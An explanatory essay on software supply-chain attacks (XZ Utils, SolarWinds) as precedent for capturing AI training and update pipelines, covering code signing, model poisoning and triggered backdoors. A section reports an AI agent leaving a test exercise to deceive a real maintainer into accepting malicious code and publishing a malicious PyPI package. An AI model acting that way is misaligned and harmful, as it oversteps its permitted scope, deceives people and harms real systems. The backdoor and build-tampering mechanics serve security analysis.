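# Software supply-chain compromises as precedent for capturing AI training and update pipelines

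## How software and AI models are built, signed and updated

A software supply chain is the set of people, code, tools and servers that a program passes through before it runs on a user's machine. In a supply-chain compromise, an intruder alters the program somewhere along that path, and users then install the altered version through a channel they trust. AI models reach their users along a similar path, except that a training run, rather than a programmer, sets most of their behaviour. Where armed forces or police put such models into drones, vehicles or other machines, the behaviour of many machines depends on one source. The advantage of controlling that source depends on how the path works and on whether the intruder wants to read the machines' data, stop them from working, or command them.

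### From source code to an installed program

A navigation program that runs in a large fleet of vehicles, for example, begins as source code, which is text that programmers write in a programming language. They keep it in a repository, a server that records each change. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry specification for supply-chain security, places source at the start of the chain and defines it as whatever people wrote or reviewed directly. Intruders can tamper with software even at this stage, as when attackers broke into the repository server of the programming language PHP and inserted two malicious changes.

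Almost all programs include dependencies, which are pieces of code written by others. The navigation program will use them to draw maps, unpack files or encrypt connections, and most of them have dependencies of their own. SLSA lists a case in which an attacker gained control of a harmless-looking dependency called event-stream and published a malicious package without any matching change to its source code. The XZ Utils backdoor, a hidden function in a widely used compression tool, also reached other software through a dependency.

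A processor cannot run source code directly, so a build system (the computers and scripts that do the conversion) fetches the source and its dependencies, translates them into machine instructions and packs the result into a file. People can read that file only with great effort, so a reviewer who approved the source has still not seen what the vehicles will run. The SolarWinds intruders exploited this by altering a program during its build. One remedy is a reproducible build, which gives the same file, bit for bit, each time it is run from the same inputs, so an outsider can repeat it and compare the results. This does not protect the other steps in the supply chain, since, according to SLSA, a faithful build of malicious source still produces a malicious program.

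The maker then signs the finished package and puts it on an update server. The software in each vehicle periodically checks the server for a newer version, downloads it, verifies the signature and installs it, often without the owner doing anything. An attacker who can write to the server may not need to compromise the build, because they can replace the package directly, which is what signatures are meant to prevent. In the Codecov case, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage from which users downloaded directly.

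### What a signature proves

A digital signature starts from a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. Changing one letter of the file produces a hash that looks unrelated to the original, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing hashes. A hash alone does not protect against an intruder on the server that publishes both the file and the hash, because the intruder can replace both.

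To close that hole the maker uses a pair of keys, a public one that anyone may have and a private one that stays secret. In RSA, an old scheme still in wide use, the public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. The private key is a third number, *d*, which is easy to compute for someone who knows the primes and, as far as the scheme's users trust, infeasible for anyone else. To sign a file with hash *h*, the maker computes

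*s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*,

that is, the remainder on dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The user's machine computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and compares the result with the hash it has worked out from the file itself. If the two agree, someone who held *d* signed this exact file. (Real systems first pad *h* to a standard length, which does not alter the principle.)

The machine must also know whose public key it is using. A certificate is an electronic document that ties a public key to an identity. It is signed by a certification authority, an organisation that checks the maker's identity. The machine accepts the authority's signature because its operating system came with a list of trusted authorities. Built-in device software, or firmware, often does without this outside party. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) explain in *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US National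 Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA), that a single organisation typically writes the firmware, approves it, guards the private key and installs the matching public key in the device. This leaves fewer outsiders who could make a mistake or notice one. The paper also warns that without a certification authority, security depends entirely on the private key, which the maker cannot easily replace later.

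A certification authority can revoke a certificate before it expires. The CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Code Signing Certificates* (2026), the common rules for public certification authorities, require authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours when they have evidence that its private key was compromised or reasonable assurance that someone signed malware with it. Authorities may wait longer if a software supplier requests a delay because immediate revocation would cause widespread damage. Certificates issued since March 2026 may last at most 460 days.

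Revoking a signing certificate can invalidate every program signed with it, even if most of them are sound. Authorities therefore choose a date from which the certificate counts as invalid, and software should continue to accept code with a trusted time stamp from before that date. If an intruder began signing malware earlier than anyone suspected, malware time-stamped before that date can also be accepted. A vehicle that never checks for revocations, or has no connection for checking them, will accept the old key regardless.

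A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain private key signed a certain file, but not that the file is harmless, or even that the named maker knew what was in it. HARICA, a Greek certification authority, tells its customers that code signing confirms who published the software and that it hasn't been changed since, but not that it is safe or of good quality. Cooper and colleagues list threats that include theft of the private key, a certificate issued to the wrong party, and an intrusion into the development systems before signing. In the last case the signature is genuine, so checking it does not reveal any tampering.

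All of this assumes that nobody can work out a private key from a public one, and that assumption now looks less safe. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and described no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards, newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. NIST's October report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), had already set out a plan for moving digital signatures to such schemes. A website can make that move with a software change, but a weapon or vehicle with an old public key fixed in its hardware may need new parts.

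### From training data to a deployed model

Suppose the navigation company replaces its program with an AI model that plans routes and takes spoken orders. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it behaves. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes "symbolic" artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from "trained" ones. A person can infer what a script does by reading it, but can't do the same with a model's weights.

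Building an AI model starts with data. The developer gathers web pages, purchased data and its own records, pays people to label some of this material, and runs scripts that filter the rest and remove duplicates. Any of these sources can change without notice. If a vendor alters how it cleans its data, the change enters the training set and goes unnoticed unless someone recorded the earlier state. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that an outsider can also plant material in public data without any access to the developer, though such an attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering or has the intended effect.

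The next step is pre-training, a long, expensive run that sets the model's weights from scratch using a very large dataset. Few organisations can afford it, so our company will probably start from a model that someone else pre-trained, and will then depend on something whose contents it cannot read. Post-training then adapts the model. Developers fine-tune it on examples of the task and train it further on ranked preferences, where people or other models judge which of several answers is best. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international report of that name, describes improvements in capability as increasingly the result of post-training. Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that tampering with it would usually take an insider. They also suspect that developers vet it less strictly than public data. Tampering with user ratings would not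 take an insider, since anyone with an account can supply them.

During training the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Evaluators test a candidate checkpoint with questions and hostile prompts, and release it if the scores meet their thresholds. The company may then compress the weights to fit the vehicle's computer, sign the file and send it out like any other update. If the model runs on a provider's servers instead, users receive no file, and a routing rule can switch them to another version without any change on their side. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. The change came through the supplier's ordinary control over the model, without an intruder, and customers could not go back to the earlier version. Logs and ratings from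 use become part of the data for the next round of training.

A developer can hash and sign a checkpoint as easily as a program, and Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing so because it reveals whether an attacker has swapped the approved weights for others. But the hash only identifies the file and does not show how the weights were trained. An outsider cannot check the training by repeating it, because two runs of the same procedure end in different weights. Graphics processors finish their work in varying order, which changes the rounding errors, and these small differences compound over millions of steps. An intruder who controls the training computers can therefore send out a poisoned checkpoint with a valid provenance attestation, the signed record of how the developer made it and from what.

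The model chain also includes all of the software chain, since training and serving run on ordinary programs. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for AI work and found that it contains, directly or indirectly, 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. The table compares the two chains link by link.

| Link | Conventional program | AI model | Does the model's link have a software counterpart? |
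|---|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Source code that people write and can review | Web pages, purchased data, labels, ratings | No: outsiders can shape the product without anyone accepting their contribution |
| Outside parts | Dependencies | Dependencies, plus a pre-trained model | Partly: nobody can read the pre-trained model as code |
| Production | Build, in principle repeatable bit for bit | Pre-training, different weights each time | No: a second run cannot confirm the first |
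| Adjustment | Change to the source, then a new build | Post-training, which alters the weights themselves | No: no readable list of changes in behaviour |
| Checking | Code review and tests | Evaluation of sampled behaviour | Partly: tests, but no equivalent of code review |
| Signing | Signature on the package | Signature on the checkpoint | Yes |
| Delivery | Update server | Update server, or a switch at the provider | Yes |
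| Feedback | Bug reports that programmers act on | Logs and ratings that enter the next training run | No: use of the product can itself change the product |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp in practice, since many ordinary builds are not reproducible and many dependencies go unread. But a suspicious software user who has the source can at least read it and try to reproduce the build. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry or restore them to a clean state. A developer can reload an older checkpoint, but that helps only if the poisoning happened after the checkpoint was saved.

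### Reading, disabling and directing

For armed machines, it is more useful to sort attacks by what the intruder wants to do than by what they damage. Security specialists usually sort them by whether they damage the confidentiality of information, its integrity (freedom from tampering), or the availability of a system.

An intruder who wants to read secrets, such as messages, positions, camera images or model weights, needs code that runs unnoticed and a way to send the data out. The owners keep control of their machines. Disabling the machines is simpler, because a crude fault in an update may be enough, and the intruder needs no return connection and little knowledge of what the machines are for. However, the owners will soon see that something is wrong, and the intruder cannot command machines that no longer work.

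Directing machines is much harder. They have to keep working and do what the intruder wants, even in situations the intruder may not have foreseen. The intruder needs either a live channel for orders or behaviour planted in advance and set off by a condition called a trigger. The rightful operators must also fail to notice, or fail to regain control, for as long as the intruder needs the machines.

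Banerjee and Aarne make a related distinction between sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. One of their examples of subversion is a drone that behaves normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield and then does not attack. Under the categories used here, this is selective disabling, because the attacker can protect whatever carries the marker but cannot send the drone anywhere. Evidence about one aim may therefore be of little use in judging another. For example, if intruders read files on thousands of computers, that shows they had wide reach, but not whether they could have run those computers for their own ends.

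A plotter who wants soldiers to turn on their own government has to persuade, deceive or coerce each of them, and any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody. Automated forces that run copies of one model share its weights, so a change to the common source reaches every machine that installs the update. The argument that automated forces would make coups easier starts from this difference, but it applies only to machines that install the update. A machine that is out of contact, or whose owner tests each version before installing it, keeps its old weights until someone loads the new ones.

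## Winning a maintainer's trust in the XZ Utils case

The people with permission to change a program's source code are best placed to tamper with it. In a company they are employees, but in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and copy, they are often volunteers who have never met, and a stranger can earn the same permission by doing good work for long enough. Between 2021 and 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan earned it at XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools, and then used it to plant a backdoor.

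Lasse Collin, a programmer in Finland, designed the XZ file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and he maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. The tools are small and few people think about them, but Linux distributions depend on them heavily. Distributions such as Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora combine Linux with thousands of other programs into an installable system. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. The attacker was targeting only one program, which loaded the XZ code indirectly.

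### From first patch to release rights

Nearly all the public dealings between Collin and Jia Tan are preserved in mailing lists and the project's history, and Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) puts them in order. On 29 October 2021, Jia Tan sent the project a small file of editor settings. A month later, Jia Tan sent a fix for a problem with reproducible builds, followed by other patches that look harmless even in retrospect. The same account also contributed to other projects. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* (2024), an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, counts more than 500 patches to several projects from early 2022 onwards, which gave the name a believable history. One 2021 change, to the libarchive library, now looks suspicious. According to an article quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), it replaced a function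 with a less secure variant, and nobody noticed.

In April 2022 a second newcomer, Jigar Kumar, began complaining on the mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a third, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, said that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens replied sympathetically and suggested that Collin pass the main version on to someone else. By 29 June Collin was describing Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

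The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks someone probably invented the senders to push Collin into giving up control. They told Collin, an overworked volunteer, that he was failing his users and that somebody helpful was ready to take over. None of their messages contained a threat or an offer.

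Jia Tan gained rights over the project gradually. Jia Tan joined its organisation on GitHub, the site that hosted its code, in October 2022, and was adding changes directly to the repository by the end of December. In March 2023 Jia Tan built and published a first release, and arranged to receive the reports from a Google service that automatically searches open-source programs for bugs. That June another newcomer, Hans Jansen, contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later exploited. In a statement under his user name, Larhzu (2024), Collin says that he kept sole control of the project's main website and his own copy of the repository, and that Jia Tan had access only to what GitHub hosted. That access was enough for the attack because it let Jia Tan publish releases on GitHub.

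Jia Tan's first patch came almost 28 months before the first malicious release. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) finds that only eight of the project's commits, or recorded changes, contained malicious code, and that most of Jia Tan's activity matched ordinary open-source practice. A colleague who checked this track record would therefore have found good reasons to trust Jia Tan.

### How the backdoor reached the login program

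The malicious code came in two parts, neither of which looked suspicious alone. Jia Tan added the first part to the public repository on 23 February 2024, in test files for the compression tools. A compression project needs damaged and unusual archives to check that its tools can handle them. A note in the repository had long explained that many of these files were made by hand and had no more readable source, so a reviewer had no particular reason to ask what two more unreadable files contained.

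The second part was a script that unpacked the hidden code during the build. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the source that distributions build from, and not in the repository. Release archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so an additional one did not stand out. Anyone who read the repository saw the test files but not the script. Collin points out that the files are harmless without it. Jia Tan signed the archives as the project's authorised maintainer, so the signatures were genuine.

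The first archive, version 5.6.0, came out on 24 February. Its script acted only if someone was building a Debian or Red Hat package for Linux on the common 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. A developer who compiled the same archive privately would normally have got a clean program. Freund (2024), whose message *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* made the attack public, suspects that the package condition was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. The SolarWinds intruders had to get into a company's build system, whereas here the distributions ran the script on their own machines as part of their normal work.

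The attack targeted sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on most Linux servers, which is how administrators control them. sshd does not use XZ compression, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions had modified it to report its status to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. The modified version loaded a systemd library, which loaded liblzma, the compression library in XZ Utils. Code from a volunteer's compression project therefore ran inside sshd with sshd's privileges. The sshd developers could not have found this connection in their own source code, because it existed only in the distributions' modified copies. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not make the modification, so a compromised copy of XZ could not reach sshd on their systems.

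When a Linux program starts, it fills in a table with the addresses of the library functions it will call, then locks the table against changes. *The xz attack shell script*, Cox's companion piece, explains that a library can run a short routine before the table is locked, usually to choose the fastest version of a function for the processor. Hans Jansen's speed improvement had added this feature to XZ, and the backdoor used it to replace the address of a function that sshd calls when checking an RSA login key, so that these checks went through the attacker's code first.

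### One private key

To use the backdoor, an attacker would try to log in with a specially made RSA key. Securelist's *XZ backdoor* describes how the attacker could put an encrypted command and a digital signature in the key's number *n*, which is normally the product of two primes. The backdoor code in sshd decrypted the command and checked the signature against a public key, which the backdoor's author had scattered bit by bit across 456 processor instructions to make it hard to find. If the signature was valid, the server ran the command with full administrator rights or let the attacker log in with any password. The code could also suppress log entries recording the attacker's access. Other users could still log in as normal, apart from a delay.

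The attacker held the matching private key and could therefore block other people's commands, just as a software maker blocks false updates. The signature also covered a hash of the server's public key, so a command recorded on one server would fail on any other. Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, passed on an early assessment by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who called the backdoor "gated/unreplayable" for these reasons. "Unreplayable" was slightly too strong, because a finding reproduced in the grugq, a security newsletter, shows that someone who captured a genuine command could reuse it against the same server, partly because the signature did not cover the whole command. An eavesdropper might have broken into that server this way, but the captured command would not have worked on others.

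Anyone who finds a simpler backdoor, such as a secret password written into the program, can use it. Criminals or a rival spy service could exploit it on every affected machine, and defenders could test for it across the internet. Knowing every line of the XZ backdoor's code was not enough to use it, so the attacker had prepared for exclusive control before any server was infected. Exclusive control helps a thief of secrets by keeping competitors out and delaying discovery. It is nearly essential for someone who wants to command machines, because anyone else with access could countermand their orders.

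This control still had limits. The keyholder had to reach each server over a network and sign a separate command for it, and an owner could cut off the keyholder's access by disconnecting the server or replacing the library. The keyholder's purpose is unknown. Schneier notes that nobody had seen the backdoor in use, and that it could have been used to steal encryption keys, install malware or do almost anything else.

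### Discovery

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who says he is not a security researcher, had noticed odd behaviour over several weeks on computers running Debian's development version. Remote logins took a lot of processor time, and Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, was reporting faults. He timed a login that was bound to fail, and it took 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 seconds with the new one. The delay came from the backdoor's slow search through sshd's tables in memory. Freund first thought that someone had tampered with Debian's package, then traced the fault to the XZ releases themselves. He alerted Debian and a private list of distribution security teams on 28 March 2024 and published his findings the next day.

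Red Hat's distributions had run into the Valgrind errors on 4 March, before he saw any symptoms. Jia Tan responded with a decoy fix, then quietly replaced the two test files and released the result as version 5.6.1 on 9 March. There was a second reason to hurry. At the end of February, a developer trimming systemd's dependencies had proposed that its library stop loading liblzma, and the project accepted the change on 5 March. The change would close the route into sshd once distributions adopted it.

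Jia Tan had already been emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version into Fedora. On 25 March Hans Jansen returned after nine months to ask Debian to take 5.6.1, and other unfamiliar accounts wrote in to support him. When a Debian contributor objected to such a large change coming from someone other than the package's maintainer, one of these accounts complained about "a policy debate" and asked for the problem just to be fixed. Debian's development version took 5.6.1 on 27 March. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on 28 March, the day Freund reported the backdoor.

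The two versions had by then reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch Rawhide and the Fedora 40 beta. Linux Compatible, a news site, also lists notices from Kali Linux, Arch and Gentoo, though the last two had never connected the library to sshd. These were mostly pre-release or frequently updated systems run by enthusiasts and developers, rather than the stable versions found on most servers. Debian withdrew 5.6.1 on the day of the report. Two days later it stopped building packages to reinstall its build machines, apparently in case the malicious code had spread to them.

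### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is. Securelist sets out three possibilities: a small team that planned the whole operation over three years, one person who used all the identities, or a genuine contributor whom a team manipulated in early 2024, in which case the complaints of 2022 may have been a coincidence. The malicious changes were made outside the account's usual working hours, which could mean that a second person was using the account or that one person was in a hurry. Freund considered whether somebody had broken into an innocent developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

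Attempts to identify the operator of the Jia Tan account have mostly found little evidence. The only public clue to a location is an IP address in Singapore that belongs to a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a user is. Time stamps on the code changes looked more promising, but *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Bachmeyer, 2024) quotes the analyst Alejandro Colomar admitting a mistake in how he interpreted them. A system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept (2024) that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. The Nightly, an Australian news site, later reported that a Chinese citizen had claimed responsibility in an online chat, but the claim remains unconfirmed. In Mastronardi's book about the case, *Half a Second* (2026), the operator is still unidentified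 and may remain so.

This also leaves the amount of labor behind the attack unknown. If a team worked on it full time, it may be that mainly governments have the resources for such patient infiltration, but if one person did it all, any skilled programmer with two years to spare could have done the same.

### Openness or luck

Supporters of open-source software can point out that a stranger caught the backdoor because he could inspect the code. Freund traced a slow login through three pieces of software by different makers, compared the release archive with the repository and published what he found, all without asking anyone's permission. Florian Weimer, another developer, isolated the injected code, and volunteers worked out how it operated within days. If the product had been closed, Freund could have done little more than report the slow login to the vendor.

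On the other hand, the repository had been open to everyone for five weeks, and nobody had found the backdoor by reading it. Freund found it only because it was poorly made, with a slow search through memory and code that caused errors. Mastronardi credits the discovery to "a chain of luck and hard-won instinct". Malka argues that distributions could have caught the backdoor mechanically through reproducible builds, but none did.

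Freund seems to have noticed the attack more because of luck than because the software was open, but openness seems to be the better explanation for why the attack collapsed within days afterwards. This distinction matters for closed software, which includes most of the software in weapons. A user of a closed system may be as lucky as Freund and notice that something is slow, but can only report it to the maker and hope that the person who reads the report didn't cause the problem.

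It is also hard to say how often such attempts succeed, because a successful one would leave no public record. Securelist reports that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, found similar approaches to other projects soon afterwards and thought XZ was highly likely not an isolated case. The event-stream takeover was an earlier example.

### An AI agent and a real maintainer

In July 2026 an AI agent tried, unprompted, to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse, so conditions differed from those of public use. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, went outside the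 exercise and tried to deceive the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. In an earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed this and several other incidents partly on weak operational security. It also named two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

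The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), compared with Jia Tan's 28 months. But the agent was a stranger who needed somebody's approval, while Jia Tan had spent those months reaching a position that required none. The test does not show that an agent could keep up a false identity for two years. Cheap labour does not remove the wait either, since Collin had known Jia Tan's work for more than a year before giving Jia Tan the right to change the code.

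Labour was nevertheless a large part of what the XZ operation required. Someone had to write hundreds of useful patches, answer bug reports and keep several personas active. If AI agents can do most of that work, one operator could try to win the trust of dozens of projects at once and wait for any one of their maintainers to tire. A long record of good contributions would then be weaker evidence of a contributor's intentions, because it would take so little effort to produce. AI companies have a related problem with trusted employees, although they have the advantage of meeting the people they hire.

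For now, much depends on whether a person has to give approval. AISI described the margin in several of its cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". In a separate incident, during a test that should have had no internet access, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python programmers install their software. Publishing there requires an account but no maintainer's consent. Anthropic (2026) reports that 15 real systems installed the package.

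## Tampering with the build in the SolarWinds case

Jia Tan had to wait for Linux distributions to build the poisoned XZ release, but the intruders at SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells network management software, got into the company's own build system. From March to June 2020, SolarWinds shipped their backdoor in signed updates to Orion, a suite of programs that administrators use to monitor and configure the machines on a network. Many of the largest American companies and much of the federal government used Orion. Investigators named the backdoor SUNBURST and the tool that inserted it during the build SUNSPOT.

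### A long preparation

SolarWinds first dated the intrusion to 4 September 2019 because investigators had found no earlier suspicious activity (Krebs on Security, 2021). By May 2021, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, they had found that the intruders used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019. The intruders therefore probably arrived in January 2019 or earlier. The company could not establish how they got in, but thought the most likely routes were an unknown flaw in another firm's product, a guessed password, or a deceptive message to an employee.

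In October 2019 the intruders made a harmless trial change. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found that an Orion version from that month contained an empty class, a named container for program code, where the intruders later put the backdoor. SolarWinds sent the October version to its customers, so the intruders learned that a change made during the build would pass through testing, signing and delivery without anyone objecting. A developer who noticed the empty class would probably have taken it for a leftover from unfinished work.

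A time stamp inside SUNSPOT suggests that the intruders compiled it on 20 February 2020. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* gives the same date for when they began inserting the backdoor into Orion. The first compromised updates reached customers in March, and three versions of Orion carried the backdoor. In June, six months before SolarWinds knew about it, the intruders removed their code from the build environment, and later versions of Orion were clean. Nobody has publicly explained why they stopped. They may have had all the access they wanted, and each further build gave developers another chance to catch them.

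### Swapping one file during the build

In *SUNSPOT*, CrowdStrike, one of the security firms that SolarWinds hired, reconstructs how the tool worked. SUNSPOT started whenever the build server did, under a file name that resembled a normal part of Windows. Every second, it checked the running programs for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that directs a build. When it found MsBuild running, it read the program's instructions from memory to see which product the server was building, and did nothing unless that product was Orion.

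If the software being built was Orion, SUNSPOT computed the hash of one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and compared it with a hash the intruders had stored in advance. A match meant that this was the version for which they had prepared a replacement. SUNSPOT then saved a copy of the original and put the replacement in its place before the compiler, which translates the source code during a build, read the file. The compiler translated the replacement along with the genuine files, and SUNSPOT restored the original when the build ended.

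The intruders took care to avoid build errors, because a failed build would have led a developer to look for the cause. If either the original file or the replacement had an unexpected hash, SUNSPOT did not modify the build. The replacement file turned compiler warnings off just before the inserted lines and back on just after them, so the compiler would not flag the new code. The lines that started the backdoor were in a block that silently discarded any error they caused. The operators could also signal SUNSPOT to finish its current job before quitting, because stopping halfway could have left Orion's source code partly altered.

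With this precaution in place, any ordinary edit to InventoryManager.cs by a SolarWinds programmer would change the file's hash and stop the insertions until the intruders supplied a new replacement. The intruders therefore had to know Orion's source code well and keep up with its development, which may be why they spent so many months studying the company first.

Source review could not have caught the tampering, because reviewers read the code in the repository, and SolarWinds found that the intruders had never modified it. The malicious file existed only on the build server, and in plain form only while a build was running. The original was back in place afterward, so comparing the server's source files with the repository would have shown no difference. In the XZ case, a careful reader could have compared the release archive with the repository, as Freund did, but SolarWinds' customers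 had neither the source nor a build of their own to compare with the product.

The signature did not help either. SolarWinds signed every release after the build, so the intruders did not need to steal the signing key, as other attackers have done. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public report on the backdoor, describes a compromised component that SolarWinds signed on 24 March 2020. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), the company's new chief executive told senators that code-signing practices had "proven to be inadequate".

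The malicious file's valid signature did not protect customers, but Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* treats it as evidence of where the intruders had gained access. If SolarWinds had really signed the file, the intruders must have reached the systems where the company developed or distributed its software.

Little in the method was specific to SolarWinds. Ramakrishna warned that the company's build process was common across the industry. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security company FireEye, called tampering with the build "a more portable attack" than changing one company's source code. To attack another company this way, the attackers would still have had to study it and prepare a new replacement file.

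### What the update did at the customer

SUNBURST consisted of about 4,000 lines of code inside a component that Orion normally loaded. In *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory analysis, Pearce calls the code only lightly obfuscated. The intruders disguised it mainly by using variable names and network messages that imitated Orion's own.

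After installation, the malware did nothing until its file was a randomly chosen 12 to 14 days old. It then checked that it was running inside the right Orion program and that the machine belonged to an organisation's network, since a test machine might stand alone. It also looked for antivirus programs and malware-analysis tools. If it found certain of these, it stopped and tried again later, and it disabled some security services. Finally, it tested its internet connection by looking up a genuine SolarWinds address.

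Because these conditions formed a trigger, an administrator who tried the update on an isolated machine for a week before installing it everywhere would have seen nothing wrong. In a report hosted by Google Cloud, analysts say they believe the checks helped SUNBURST evade antivirus software and investigators for seven months.

When all the checks passed, SUNBURST reported back through the domain name system, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. It looked up a name it had just made up, under a domain that the intruders owned. Domain name lookups are among the most ordinary traffic on any network. The name contained an identifying number for the machine and an encoded form of the organisation's own network name, so the operators could tell whose network they had reached before exchanging any messages with the machine.

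The operators then used their answer to control what SUNBURST did next. An address in certain ranges made it shut down and change a setting so that it would not start again. Another kind of answer directed it to a second server for commands. Its 18 commands let the operators list, write and delete files, run and stop programs, change Windows settings and restart the machine. The operators hid the commands in what looked like routine technical data, and SUNBURST's replies looked like Orion's own usage reports.

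The intruders used SUNBURST only to get into the networks they wanted. Mandia told senators that inside FireEye they first stole the keys and tokens that prove a user's identity, so that they could log in as employees did. He said they then read particular people's email and documents, "almost like they have collection requirements". They often deleted their backdoors once they had ordinary access. FireEye also found that they used internet addresses in the victim's own country and gave their servers names copied from the victim's network. In many cases they set up separate servers for each victim, so a defender who found one could not use it to find the others.

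### Thousands reached, about a hundred exploited

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers, of whom about 33,000 used Orion. In a filing of 14 December 2020, quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), the company said that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed a version with the malicious code. In May 2021 it estimated that the intruders had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. At the hearing, Mandia said that the code had reached over 17,000 companies, and that Microsoft had identified about 60 victims of further intrusion and the government about 100.

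By Mandia's figures, the intruders exploited between one in 170 and one in 280 of the organisations they reached. Both numbers behind this ratio are uncertain. The 18,000 figure is a count of downloads, so it includes customers who never installed the file and others who installed it on a server with no internet connection, where Orion could work but the backdoor was useless. The figure of fewer than 100 comes from a sample of domain-name records analysed by a company with an interest in a low number, although it agrees with the government's estimate. Some victims in the wider campaign did not use SolarWinds products, so the total number of victims may differ from the number reached through Orion.

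The figures also refer to customers rather than machines, and one customer could be a whole government department. The White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) puts the number of compromised federal agencies at nine. Intruders who read the email of nine agencies have achieved a great deal, even if they entered only a tiny fraction of the networks open to them.

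The attackers probably entered so few networks partly because of the labour involved. The update spread without further effort, but each deeper intrusion required people to study a network, steal the right credentials and set up servers for that victim. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the hearing that his company had estimated from the engineering work involved that at least 1,000 skilled engineers took part. That is an outsider's guess that nobody has confirmed, but even a much smaller team would have been expensive.

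Secrecy also gave the attackers a reason to limit further intrusions, since each one could expose the backdoor everywhere at once, and one eventually did. Mandia thought the group cared more about staying hidden than about completing its mission.

Neither reason would matter as much to someone who wanted to disable machines. The intruders could have sent the same order to stop a program or restart to every server still accepting commands, without studying the networks first. The low ratio reflects what spies wanted and could manage, and it is a poor guide to how many machines they could have damaged. It is a better guide to how many they could have directed, since making each network do something useful required knowledge of that network. But a fleet of identical vehicles might need only one set of orders, unlike thousands of different corporate networks.

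### Missed warnings and discovery

The US Department of Justice saw signs of the attack in late May 2020 but did not recognise what it had found. According to Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (2023), which cites WIRED, the department noticed a server running a trial version of Orion communicating with an unfamiliar external system. Investigators later found Teardrop, a program the intruders used for deeper intrusions, on the department's networks and others.

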